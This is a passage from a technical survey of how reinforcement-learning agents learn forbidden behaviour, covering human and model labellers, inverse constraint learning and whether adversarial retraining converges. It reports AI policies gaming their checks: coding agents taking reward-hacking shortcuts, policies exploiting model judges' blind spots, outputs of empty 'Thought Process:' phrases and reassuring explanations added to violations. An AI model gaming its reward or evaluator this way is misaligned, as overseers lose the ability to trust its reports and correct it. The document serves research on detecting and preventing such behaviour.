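RAQ alone uses very little of the robot's experience, because a run yields tens of thousands of states but only a few dozen labels. The researchers therefore combined it with VICE. The combined system, VICE-RAQ, treats every visited state as a failure unless the person has labeled it a success, so only a "yes" changes a label. Each "yes" corrects the error that VICE makes once the policy begins to succeed, which is to count successful states as failures.

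The cleared image also stays among the visited states, so it appears in the training data under both labels. The mug task had about 6,200 visited states and at most 105 successes. If training draws equally from both groups, one cleared image has about 60 times the weight of one visited state, so the person's label outweighs the other.

The researchers tested four methods on a real robot arm with camera images, starting from 80 examples of success per task. Each figure is the success rate over 10 trials.

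| Task | Labels from the person | Fixed classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The label counts apply to RAQ and VICE-RAQ. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours of robot time. VICE and RAQ failed on different tasks, which suggests that the free negatives and the human answers correct different errors. Simulations with five runs per method also support this. On the task of opening a cabinet door, VICE-RAQ succeeded almost every time in all five runs, while VICE and RAQ each failed in some runs.

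Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, but the difference from the fixed classifier is far too large to be chance. The experiment also assumed that the person always answered correctly, which is safer when they are judging whether a mug is on a coaster than whether someone has broken a promise.

### Labelling whole episodes

In the segment verdicts of Chirra and colleagues, one unsafe state makes the whole segment unsafe. A classifier can learn from these verdicts by multiplying together the probabilities that each state is safe, but over 1,000 steps at 0.99 each, the product is about 0.00004, and training on numbers this small is unstable. Copying each segment's label to its states avoids this problem but can mislabel harmless states. The classifier's best estimate of the probability that a state is safe is then the fraction of the state's appearances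 that fall in safe segments. A harmless state that appears 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones gets 0.4 and is wrongly classified as unsafe.

In theory, these errors can only make the learned cost higher than the true cost, because an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe. A policy that stays within its cost limit according to the classifier therefore also stays within it under the true cost. This guarantee requires that the labels cover every state and that the evaluator never makes a mistake.

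False alarms are also harder to correct than missed violations, as the delivery example in route 4 showed. The policy avoids states the classifier forbids, so the evaluator never sees evidence that a forbidden state was acceptable. Chirra and colleagues give this as one reason their agents became too cautious when the system kept only about two rounds of feedback.

The number of episodes the evaluator had to judge varied widely between tasks, even though the system submitted only those with enough unfamiliar states. In a swimming task where one verdict covered a whole episode, about 650 verdicts were enough. Tasks with obstacles needed a verdict on every state, because the agent touches an obstacle so briefly that a label for the whole episode hardly helps to locate the contact. In one of these tasks, the system submitted about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million states. A script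 played the evaluator, but a person who took 0.8 seconds per state, as the Pong overseer did, would have to work for 73 days without a break.

There is some theoretical support for selecting unfamiliar states. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor but cannot undo a catastrophe. They prove that in general any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of rules that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the rate of questions can fall towards zero while the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in states close to those it has already asked about and asks for help in the rest.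 So labelling effort can safely taper off if the norm is regular enough to learn from examples, but it is far from clear that a norm such as honesty is.

### Stronger models as labellers

A language model can judge thousands of episodes overnight, and in 2026 researchers routinely use one. The best evidence on its accuracy comes from studies of reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Judging whether an agent cheated is similar to judging whether it broke a norm.

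Models judge clear cases well. *hacktrace* (2026) reports an audit of 305 records of coding agents, nearly all labeled by a model. A human annotator who could not see the labels agreed with 97.0% of them on whether the agent had taken a shortcut, but with only 78.5% on the exact kind of shortcut. The annotator used a language model to help read the code, which may have raised the agreement. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), model judges agreed with human labels 88% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 93% of the time. The judges found 86% of the cases that the people had marked. They had the most trouble with the categories on which the two people agreed least.

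Hard cases matter more here than these averages suggest, because a policy under pressure to avoid detection will tend to produce them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 judge the results. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers also collected human verdicts on 25 runs, most of them difficult, and each model matched the human verdict on only 19. The models agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, and the human verdict matched theirs on 18 of those. The sample is small and deliberately unrepresentative, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as proof that they are right.

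Some of the mistakes model judges make follow a pattern. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), researchers read the reasoning of models that had judged coding agents and found that they gave too much weight to signs that the user had agreed to the agent's actions and to the agent's apparent awareness of its own conduct. The judges also tended to dismiss degraded solutions as poor engineering, even when given a more pointed prompt. A policy in training could learn to exploit these patterns by adding a reassuring explanation to its violations.

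A labeller also needs the right evidence. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the agent's record of its actions and the final result, but no information about what had happened on the host computer or how the agent had obtained its score. The model labelled 36.4% of 40 cases correctly, worse than a coin toss. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as exploits. The reliable labels in that study drew on other material, such as the grading program's source code. In the delivery example, the equivalent mistake would be judging the robot from a photograph of the parcel on the doorstep when a map of its route was available.

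A model's score can measure the wrong thing. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) used a vision-language model, which compares images with text, to give a simulated racing car a danger signal, and showed the signal rising several steps before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) audited a safety score of this type in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*. The score changed about twenty steps before contact, but the change was clear when hazards were far away and indistinguishable from zero when they were near. Negating the captions that described safe driving made almost no difference. The score mostly measured how closely the picture resembled a racing car on a track, the scene all the captions described. When Tetteh and Fleming trained agents in another driving environment with a constant in place of the score, they found no difference in the rate of catastrophes. Good results from a trained policy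 therefore do not prove that its labeller recognises violations.

Most practical schemes keep people involved. *DreamGuard* (2026) labels the step at which an agent's behaviour first becomes hazardous. Where existing labels are unreliable, GPT-5.1 proposes a step, two people review it independently, and an adjudicator settles disagreements. The step has to create a concrete hazard, not just look suspicious. If the record doesn't show which step that is, the episode keeps its overall label and gets no step label. Labelling the step is a workable way to handle the case of the stolen key, in which the reward arrives long after the act.

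Having two people review every label is expensive. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reduced the human share by having a vision-language model choose the better of two clips of a simulated robot. The system keeps the label if it roughly agrees with the prediction of the reward model being trained, reverses it if the two strongly disagree, and sends a sample of the remaining labels to a person. With 1,000 human labels, it matched a standard method that used 2,000, but the robots did not learn the tasks when there were no human labels.

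This way of dividing the work would be risky in adversarial retraining because people review only the uncertain cases, and a loophole is a case that a model gets wrong with high confidence. If the vision-language model and the reward model both label the same exploit acceptable, the label counts as clean and no person checks it.

### How labelling errors steer the policy

Suppose a policy could use 50 different loopholes, and the labeller recognises 86% of them, the rate at which the model judges found the cases that people had marked. Over several rounds, the loop closes those 43 loopholes. The labeller wrongly clears the other 7, and the policy moves to whichever of these gives the highest reward. From then on, the labeller clears every violation the policy commits, even though its average accuracy on the original 50 has not changed. If the developers also add cleared candidates to the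 data as examples of lawful conduct, retraining teaches the classifier to permit these violations.

This assumes the labeller always gives the same verdict on the same loophole. If its mistakes were random, a violation it cleared in one round would probably come up again in the next, and the labeller would catch it then. An error the policy can repeat may do far more damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model judge accepted certain empty phrases as correct answers, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

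That judge supplied the reward directly. In adversarial retraining, the labeller's decisions train the classifier and affect the policy only when the classifier changes, so the policy has far fewer chances to probe the labeller's judgment. The pressure is weaker, but over many rounds it pushes the policy in the same direction.

A blind spot causes trouble only if the policy reaches it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites a small model judge that failed many tests with prepared trick answers, yet the policy in training never exploited it, while a more accurate judge derived from it was exploited. Besides testing a labeller on a fixed set of tricky cases, developers therefore need to know which of those cases their policy is likely to produce. The danger is greatest on difficult tasks, where an accepted exploit may be the only attempt that earns any reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

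A stronger labeller helps, but it still makes mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the rate of undeserved credit climbed when a policy was trained against a weak judge, but not when one was trained against a stronger judge. Of the credit the stronger judge newly gave, the undeserved share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. These figures are conservative, because credit counted as undeserved only when every member of a reference panel rejected it.

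The reasoning behind RAQ suggests that people should use their limited time to review the candidates that the model labeller cleared, starting with those that earn the most reward. In the example with 50 loopholes, all 7 survivors are in this group, and checking the candidates labelled as violations or uncertain would find few of them. Human review will still miss some violations, because people find many of the same cases difficult, but reviewers can look at evidence that the model never received, such as the map of the robot's route.

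## Can good conduct alone teach the classifier what to forbid?

Most of these methods depend on a judge who can recognise a violation. Recordings of people doing a job properly are often easier to get, and they contain indirect evidence about the rules. If a skilled worker keeps passing up an action that would have earned more, that action is probably forbidden. Inverse constraint learning uses this inference to train a classifier. It is called "inverse" because it infers the rule from conduct, whereas ordinary constrained training starts with a known rule and trains a policy to follow it.

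*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses two bridges to illustrate how an expert's behavior can reveal a constraint. An agent earns more reward the faster it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is the quicker route. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, but the simulator has no lion, so an agent trained in the simulator walks into it. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. An agent that sees the expert accept a lower reward can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, even if it never learns what.

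### Scoring a prohibition by the conduct it explains

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this inference into a calculation. They assume that the expert is "noisily optimal", choosing among the permitted courses of action with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. Let τ be a trajectory (everything the agent sees and does in one episode), r(τ) its total reward and C the set of forbidden states and actions. Then

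P(τ | C) = exp(β·r(τ)) / Z(C) if τ stays out of C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β·r) over every trajectory that C permits. The number β measures how single-mindedly the expert pursues reward. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and at a very large β the expert always takes the best permitted option.

The best set of prohibitions, C, makes the demonstrations most probable. Since the demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, the only way to raise that probability is to shrink the normalizing constant Z(C), which means forbidding high-reward trajectories that the expert never took. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever prohibition raises the probability most.

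In the delivery example, the courier takes route 5, which earns 4, while the other four routes earn 10, 9, 8 and 6. With β = 1 and nothing forbidden, the model gives the courier's choice a probability of 0.0016. Forbidding route 1 raises this to 0.0047, and forbidding routes 1 to 3, which all break a norm, raises it to 0.12. Forbidding route 4 as well raises it to 1, but route 4 is the lawful path through the park, so maximising the likelihood produces a false alarm.

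### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has to consider states and actions one by one and know how each action changes the state, which limits it to small worlds. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of prohibitions with a neural network ζ, which gives a state and action a score near 1 if they are permitted and near 0 if they are forbidden, so it is equivalent to 1 − f. The score of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps. With N expert trajectories τ_i and network weights θ, the average log-likelihood is

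L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i [ β·r(τ_i) + log ζ_θ(τ_i) ] − log ∫ exp(β·r(τ)) ζ_θ(τ) dτ

The first part is large when the network approves of what the expert did. The second part subtracts more the more rewarding behaviour the network permits in total. Nobody can compute the integral, which runs over every possible trajectory, but its gradient turns out to be an average over the behaviour of a policy π_θ trained for reward under the current classifier:

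∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i ∇ log ζ_θ(τ_i) − E_{τ∼π_θ} [ ∇ log ζ_θ(τ) ]

Each update thus raises the scores of the expert's trajectories and lowers the scores of the policy's. The changes cancel out where the two behave alike. As in VICE, the policy's own behaviour supplies the negative examples, but here the policy is optimised for a known task reward, so those examples are concentrated where breaking the rule increases that reward.

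The algorithm alternates between the two networks:

1. Train the policy to earn reward while keeping the expected value of 1 − ζ(τ) under a small limit.
2. Sample trajectories from this policy.
3. Update the classifier several times with the gradient above. The samples come from a policy trained on the old classifier, so weight each step by its new score divided by its old one.
4. Stop updating when the old policy and the one that the new classifier implies have drifted too far apart, and return to step 1.

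The weighting saves time because training a policy is the slow part. Experiments on one of the simulated robots showed that both the weighting and the early stop were important.

A regulariser, an extra term in the objective, discourages needless prohibitions. The term is −δ Σ |1 − ζ_θ(τ)|, summed over the expert's and the policy's trajectories. The classifier's score ζ_θ(τ) is 1 when a trajectory is fully permitted, and any lower score reduces the objective. Anwar and colleagues set δ to 0.5 or 0.6.

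A preference for few prohibitions cannot always keep a lawful option from being forbidden, though. Suppose that each forbidden route in the delivery example carries a fixed log-likelihood penalty. Before the penalty, forbidding the four routes in order of reward adds 1.07, 1.21, 2.02 and 2.13 to the log-likelihood, so the last prohibition, the false one, adds the most. If the penalty is below about 1.6, the best choice is to forbid all four routes, and above that it is to forbid none, so no penalty leads to the right answer of forbidding only the first three. This is a simplified version of the regulariser, but the problem comes from the demonstrations, which contain nothing that distinguishes route 4 from the first three.

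### What the 2021 experiments found

One experiment tested reward hacking in LapGridWorld, where an agent should drive clockwise around a track and collects 3 points whenever it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. An agent trained on reward alone steps back and forth on one such tile and outscores the expert, who drives around the track. After learning from a single expert run of 200 steps, the agent stopped cheating and matched the expert. This was an easy case, because the trick requires an anticlockwise move, which the expert never makes.

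The other tests used two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which earned reward for distance covered in any direction. Moving backwards was easier, so the researchers forbade the robots from going more than 3 units behind the start. With 10 expert runs for the half-cheetah and 45 for the ant, the method again reached the expert's level, as did a variant of a well-known imitation method based on a discriminator. A classifier trained only once, on the expert's runs and those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse, which is evidence for repeating the cycle, as adversarial retraining does.

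The methods' results differed when Anwar and colleagues reused the constraints each method had learned from the ant on a point-like robot with a different reward and on an ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from their own method let the new robots perform at expert level. With the other two, the robots never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than robots that had no learned constraint and whose episodes ended as soon as they broke the rule. The two classifiers had forbidden too much, and the original robot's results did not show this.

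In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out drawbacks of multiplying scores along a trajectory. One unfamiliar step with a score of 0.01 multiplies the whole trajectory's score by 0.01, however well the agent recovers. A large enough reward may also outweigh the low score of a doubtful step. A score of 0.5 halves a trajectory's weight in the likelihood, but at β = 1 each extra unit of reward multiplies that weight by 2.7. Their method instead works step by step, and discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above what the expert could expect from the nearest demonstrated state.

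### A game between policy and constraint

Kim and colleagues reach a similar algorithm without assuming that the expert chooses by the exponential rule. In their zero-sum game, described earlier, the policy may incur no greater penalty under the current constraint than the expert does. The constraint player tries to penalise the policies more than the expert, so it gains nothing by forbidding behaviour that the expert shows as often as they do. With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting constraints produces a policy nearly as safe as the expert that earns at least as much reward.

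In practice, the constraint is a network trained to output 1 on the policy's states and −1 on the expert's. This training treats everything the policy does as a violation and relies on the expert's data to correct for acceptable behaviour that is mislabelled.

The first test of the game used a simulated ant with one task and 20 expert runs. One rule limited the ant's speed to 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a diagonal line. The error in the learned speed limit fell from 0.249 after the first round to 0.006 after the tenth, and the error in the line fell from 0.052 to 0.000. An adaptation of an earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which estimates the constraint only once, ended with errors of 0.246 for the speed limit and 0.311 for the line. The game's final policies earned more reward than the expert under both rules. They broke the position rule less than the expert did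 and the speed rule slightly more.

These recoveries are close to exact, but the researchers made the task much easier by giving the classifier only the relevant quantity, speed or position, and restricting it to a linear function. The classifier had little left to learn beyond where to place the boundary. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraint no longer matched the true one, although the policy was still as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

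### Why one task is not enough

Training usually rewards a policy for some randomness to keep it exploring, so it will visit nearly every state it can reach, whereas an expert doing one task visits very few. The constraint player therefore does best by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, including safe ones. The resulting constraint still works for the original task because it allows the expert's path, but it may forbid every useful route for a new task.

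Kim and colleagues learn one constraint from several tasks that have different rewards but the same rules. If the courier takes the park path on another day to deliver to a kiosk, a constraint that forbids the path would also forbid that delivery. But if the courier never crosses the flower bed on any errand, there is more reason to forbid crossing it. The game then has one policy per task, and a single constraint has to account for all of them.

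One experiment tested this in a maze whose walls a simulated ant could walk through for a penalty. The 10 tasks each had their own goal and two starting points. When the method learned from only one task's demonstrations, it inferred imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training 10 separate classifiers and using their average or strictest output also failed. One classifier trained on all the data recovered most of the true walls, and the policies matched the expert's reward and safety after a single round.

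Without this variety, a constraint learned from one task can be too strict or too lax for another, as Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) found in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. Their method first forbids everything outside the range of the expert's data, then deletes the rules that a reward-seeking agent seldom breaks in training, since the expert had little reason to break them anyway. They learned constraints from a simulated robot that either drove to a goal or pushed a box to one, avoiding hazards in both cases. On the driving task, the robot earned a reward of 13.9 at a safety cost of 27.9 with the constraint learned from driving. The constraint learned from pushing reduced the safety cost to 4.5, but it also reduced the reward to 0.5. When the robot used the driving constraint on the pushing task, the safety cost doubled from 26.2 to 54.5.

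### What identifying the true constraint would require

Even demonstrations from several tasks may not determine the constraint. They cannot distinguish two candidates that differ only in states that no expert visits and no reward leads to. Kim and colleagues prove that the true constraint is the only one that fits, up to scale, if there are as many distinct experts as combinations of state and action. Each expert must be optimal, each must have been able to earn more by breaking the rule, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. A maze reduced to 100 cells with four moves in each would require 400 experts. They consider full identification unrealistic, and also unnecessary because an agent needs a correct constraint only in the states its reward will lead it to visit.

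They offer a weaker guarantee instead. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed population, a constraint learned from enough of them will work well on average for new tasks from that population. The number required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the inverse square of the tolerated error. For 1,000 candidates, a tolerated error of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, the inequality in their proof gives about 2,100 tasks. Such bounds usually overestimate the number needed, as the maze suggests, where 10 tasks were enough. But the guarantee covers only average performance on familiar kinds of task, so it offers little protection if developers later give the agent a job with unusual incentives to break the rules.

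### A constraint that depends on what the agent can do

A learned constraint can be right for the expert but wrong for the agent. For a driver who never hits a tree, the failure set consists of the states in which the car has hit it. A larger region around that set contains the states in which the car hasn't hit the tree but is too close and too fast to avoid it. Control engineers call this region, together with the failure set, the backward reachable tube.

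Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that inverse constraint learning recovers the larger region. A perfect driver stays out of it just as strictly as out of the tree, since entering it means a crash, so the demonstrations look the same whichever of the two the driver has in mind. The ideal classifier scores a state by

c(s) = log( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

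where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. An unconstrained policy that explores fully goes everywhere, including into the doomed region, where ρ_expert is zero and the score is infinite. The proof also assumes that the expert visits every state outside that region, which no single real expert does. Several tasks together come closer.

To test this, they used Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 navigation tasks around a circular obstacle. One simulated car could change its speed and direction by up to 1.5 units, and the other by only 0.7. The constraint learned from the less agile car covered a larger area around the same obstacle. Both constraints resembled the regions that a standard solver computed from the true dynamics. Earlier studies may have missed the effect because their agents were agile enough that the learned constraint nearly matched the obstacle.

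Braking distances show why this affects transfer. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, and a lorry that brakes at half that rate needs 50. A constraint learned from the lorry would keep the car 25 metres further from every wall than necessary. Learning from the more agile vehicle is less of a problem, since the lorry can still avoid a smaller forbidden zone if it brakes early enough. Qadri and colleagues expect some loss there too, when the vehicle providing the demonstrations is only moderately agile. That doesn't follow if the more agile vehicle can do everything the clumsier one can, because it can then stay safe from any state where the clumsier one can. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from agents with different abilities and forbidding only what every learned constraint forbids.

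An action can comply with a social norm and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, an assistant that can do only one job at a time hasn't broken a promise when it accepts two jobs for the same hour, but it will have to break one later. Demonstrations by careful human assistants would teach a classifier to forbid double booking. The classifier would then raise a false alarm when the assistant is software that can do both jobs at once.

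### Rules about order

All the classifiers so far classify a state or a single step, but many norms depend on what came before. For example, leaving a shop with goods is legal only after paying for them. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) extends Kim and colleagues' game to such norms by writing the constraint in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

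A logical formula has no gradient, so the constraint player is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of formulas, recombines and mutates them, and favors those that the earlier policies break most often. A formula scores zero if any expert demonstration breaks it. The policy player then trains for reward under the winning formula. Because a formula can be evaluated only on a whole episode, the method spreads the penalty evenly over the steps.

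In one of four simulated tasks, the agent always had to avoid red regions, and had to avoid blue regions until it reached a green one. The method recovered nearly this rule from 20 demonstrations, learning a safe distance from red of 0.205 when the true distance was 0.2. In new environments, all but one of the competing methods broke the true rules in more than 85.9% of episodes, and the exception often got stuck at the start. The new method had the lowest violation rates, but on its hardest task, fitting a peg into a tilted hole, it still failed in 63.3% of episodes, where a single violation counted as a failure. For one example of a learned rule on that task, only 11.2% of the episodes that obeyed the learned rule failed, which suggests that many of the failures occurred because the policy didn't obey it. Because the learned rule is a written formula, a person can also read it and spot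 a mistake before any agent trains on it.

### Experts have other reasons for passing things up

The approach depends on treating a missed reward as a sign of a prohibition. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) shows exactly when that inference is valid. Suppose that, from some point in a demonstration, an alternative sequence of actions followed by the best lawful continuation would earn more reward than the expert did. If the expert's behaviour is the best that the rules allow, at least one of the alternative actions must break a rule; otherwise the expert would have taken them. The argument requires the reward to be known and the expert to be perfect, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect either condition to hold exactly in practice. It also doesn't identify which of the actions broke a rule.

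The assumption that actions earning more than an expert's are forbidden works well in simulation as a rule of thumb. One system learns from lawful demonstrations how the environment responds, then uses that model to find variations on the expert's actions that would earn more. It treats these as violations, so no agent has to commit one. In four mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.43 for the leading earlier method, which also needed examples of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robots, the system reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with that method.

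But most of the experts used in this field are software. Kim, Baert, Qadri and their colleagues used policies trained on the same reward, with the true rule supplied. Such an expert has no reason to pass up a reward except the rule (or imperfect training), so these experiments hardly test the assumption. People can have other reasons. The courier may avoid route 4 because nobody mentioned the park path, because another street is prettier, or because the courier has always taken route 5.

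Lowering β allows for an imperfect expert, which weakens the evidence. Once routes 1 to 3 are forbidden, each trip on route 5 multiplies the odds that route 4 is forbidden by 8.4 if β is 1, and by 2.2 if β is 0.1. But β describes random lapses, so no value of β can represent a courier who never takes route 4 because they don't know about it.

Habit can exaggerate the evidence, because the likelihood treats every demonstration as a separate decision. Even at β = 0.1, ten trips multiply the odds that route 4 is forbidden by about 2,900. If the courier chose a route once, years ago, and has repeated it since, the ten trips provide only as much evidence as one.

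Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, and that researchers usually choose among them by assuming they know the reward. If that reward omits one of the expert's tastes, such as a preference for pleasant streets, the taste is learned as a constraint. Scobee and Sastry found a good solution when they studied recordings of people walking around an obstacle. They first estimated a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, so the reward already included ordinary preferences about how to walk. This approach requires a setting in which the rule does not apply, which is much harder to arrange for honesty than for an obstacle.

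Real experts also break rules occasionally. In Scobee and Sastry's model, a single trip across the flower bed rules out every constraint that forbids it, and Cho and colleagues' formulas have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues' single-task game tolerates occasional violations because the policy only has to be as safe as the expert on average. Learning norms that most people follow most of the time requires this tolerance.

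Better-chosen demonstrations can help with some of this. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that generates the demonstrations most useful for identifying the constraint, whereas earlier methods used whatever demonstrations they were given. Developers could likewise tell the courier about the park path and offer an errand on which it saves an hour. If the courier still took the long way, ignorance would no longer explain the choice, and habit would be a less likely explanation. Taste might still explain it, and at that point it is quicker to have a labeller look at route 4 and see that it is a paved path.

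## Does repeated retraining converge?

The classifier improves in rounds, whether the labels come from a person who looks at route 4 or from an expert's conduct, and developers need to know whether the rounds converge. They could converge in several senses. The latest classifier may stop changing. It may keep changing while the average of all the classifiers so far settles. Or the share of the policy's conduct that breaks the norm may fall to zero, which is the result developers want. The classifier can stop changing without producing that result. In the delivery example with λ = 5, retraining stopped after two rounds while the robot still broke the norm on every trip.

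### Two loopholes that take turns

Suppose that loopholes A and B each earn a reward of 10, lawful work earns 6, and the classifier blocks any action it flags. To save computing time, the developers train each new classifier only on the latest batch of counterexamples. In round 1 the policy settles on A, and the new classifier blocks A. In round 2 the policy moves to B. The next batch contains only B, so the next classifier blocks B but permits A again. The policy then returns to A. This cycle can repeat forever, and the policy breaks the norm in every round.

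Averaging the classifiers can work even though each one fails on its own. Over many rounds, the mean score for each loophole is 0.5. With λ = 10, a penalty based on that score leaves each loophole a net reward of 5, less than the 6 for lawful work, so a policy trained against the average would obey the norm. With λ = 7, each loophole would net 6.5, and the average would fail too.

Cycles like this also occur in the best-known form of adversarial training, in which an attacker slightly alters a classifier's inputs and the developer trains on the altered inputs. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study it with a linear classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. If the classifier treats high values as a sign of the first class, the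 attacker shifts that class's average to −0.3 and the other's to 0.3. A classifier trained on the shifted data treats high values as a sign of the second class, so the attacker reverses the shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier never converges if there are enough such features and the training penalises large weights strongly enough. The game still has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy, and in it the classifier ignores these features. Developers can reach it by training against the worst attack on the classifier they are adjusting, instead of the attack on its predecessor.

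Keeping every counterexample ends the cycle between A and B in two rounds, because the classifier is then trained on both. This works only if the classifier can represent a rule that forbids both and permits lawful work. Suppose it can only compare one quantity, such as speed, with a single cut-off, and lawful conduct lies between A and B. At first, with 1,000 lawful examples and 100 new counterexamples per round, the best-fitting classifier blocks whichever loophole has more examples. The policy uses the other loophole until that one has more examples, and then the classifier switches. After about 22 rounds, each loophole has 1,100 examples, more than the number of lawful examples, so the best-fitting classifier forbids everything.

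### What low regret guarantees

The constraint game of Kim and colleagues comes with a guarantee about the average over rounds. Let c_i be the constraint in round i and π_i the highest-earning policy that meets it, with N rounds in all and T steps in an episode. The constraint player's score for a constraint c in round i is

ℓ_i(c) = (1/T) · [ J(π_i, c) − J(π_E, c) ]

which is the extra cost per step that c assigns to the policy compared with the expert π_E. Regret is the amount by which the best single constraint, chosen with hindsight, would have outscored the constraints actually played:

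Reg(N) = max over c of Σ_i ℓ_i(c) − Σ_i ℓ_i(c_i)

The theorem follows in four steps.

1. The true constraint c\* is one of the candidates, so it cannot have outscored the best one. Hence (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(c\*) ≤ (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(c_i) + Reg(N)/N.
2. The policy never costs more than the expert under the current constraint, so every ℓ_i(c_i) is zero or negative. Dropping those terms gives (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(c\*) ≤ Reg(N)/N.
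3. Multiplying by T turns this into a statement about whole episodes: averaged over the rounds, the policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most T·Reg(N)/N. If that holds for the average, it holds for at least one round.
4. The expert always meets a limit equal to the expert's own cost, so the policy player could have copied the expert in any round. The policy it chose therefore earns at least as much reward as the expert.

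At least one of the N constraints thus produces a policy that is nearly as safe as the expert and no less productive. The published proof reverses a sign in its last line, but the theorem is still correct. The result is useful if the algorithm is "no-regret", meaning that its average regret, Reg(N)/N, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

In the example with A and B, suppose each step spent on a violation lowers the score by 1. If the developers train only on the latest batch, every classifier scores 0 because it permits the loophole in use. A classifier that forbade both loopholes would have scored 1 each time, so the average regret stays at 1. If the developers keep all the data, the total regret reaches 2 after two rounds and stops growing, so the average after N rounds is 2/N.

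The average regret of no-regret algorithms typically shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. At that rate, keeping the excess cost below 10 in an episode of 1,000 steps would take about 10,000 rounds. The excess could still be about 316 after ten rounds, so the theorem does not explain how Kim and colleagues recovered their speed limit so closely in that time.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

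The theorem requires a convex set of candidate constraints, in which any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. The constraint player can then move gradually, for example from forbidding A to putting half a penalty on each loophole. A single cut-off allows no such intermediate step, so the classifier that used one kept switching even when it learned from all the data. Neural networks of a given size do not form a convex set either. Averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of that size computes, and averaging their weights can give a network that behaves like neither. The usual proofs of low regret therefore do not cover a network trained by gradient descent.

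The candidates must also include the true constraint. They do not include it if the network sees only the current state and the norm depends on earlier states, as with the stolen key.

Another assumption is that the policy player solves its problem completely in every round. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) studies the parent method, which infers a reward from demonstrations by repeatedly training a policy. It proves that in the worst case, the number of interactions with the environment grows as the number of actions raised to the power of the horizon. With four actions and 20 steps, that is about a trillion interactions. The paper's remedy is to start practice episodes from states that the expert visited, so that the number of interactions in each round grows only polynomially. This suits imitation, but it may weaken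 the search for loopholes, many of which lie far from anything the expert did.

An incomplete search affects the two halves of the theorem differently. The safety half requires only that the policy stay within the current limit, so it still holds if the policy fails to find a profitable violation. But it then applies only to that policy. A more capable policy trained under the same constraint may find the violation, just as new attackers found ways to beat Go programs that developers had hardened against earlier ones.

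The theorem guarantees that at least one round is good but does not show which, and the last round may be a bad one. To choose among the rounds, developers need to estimate each policy's true violations. The labels from the retraining loop cover only the selected candidates, so developers would also need labels for a random sample of each policy's conduct. They should then check the chosen policy on new episodes, because it may have had the fewest violations in a small sample by chance.

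### Averages inside a single round

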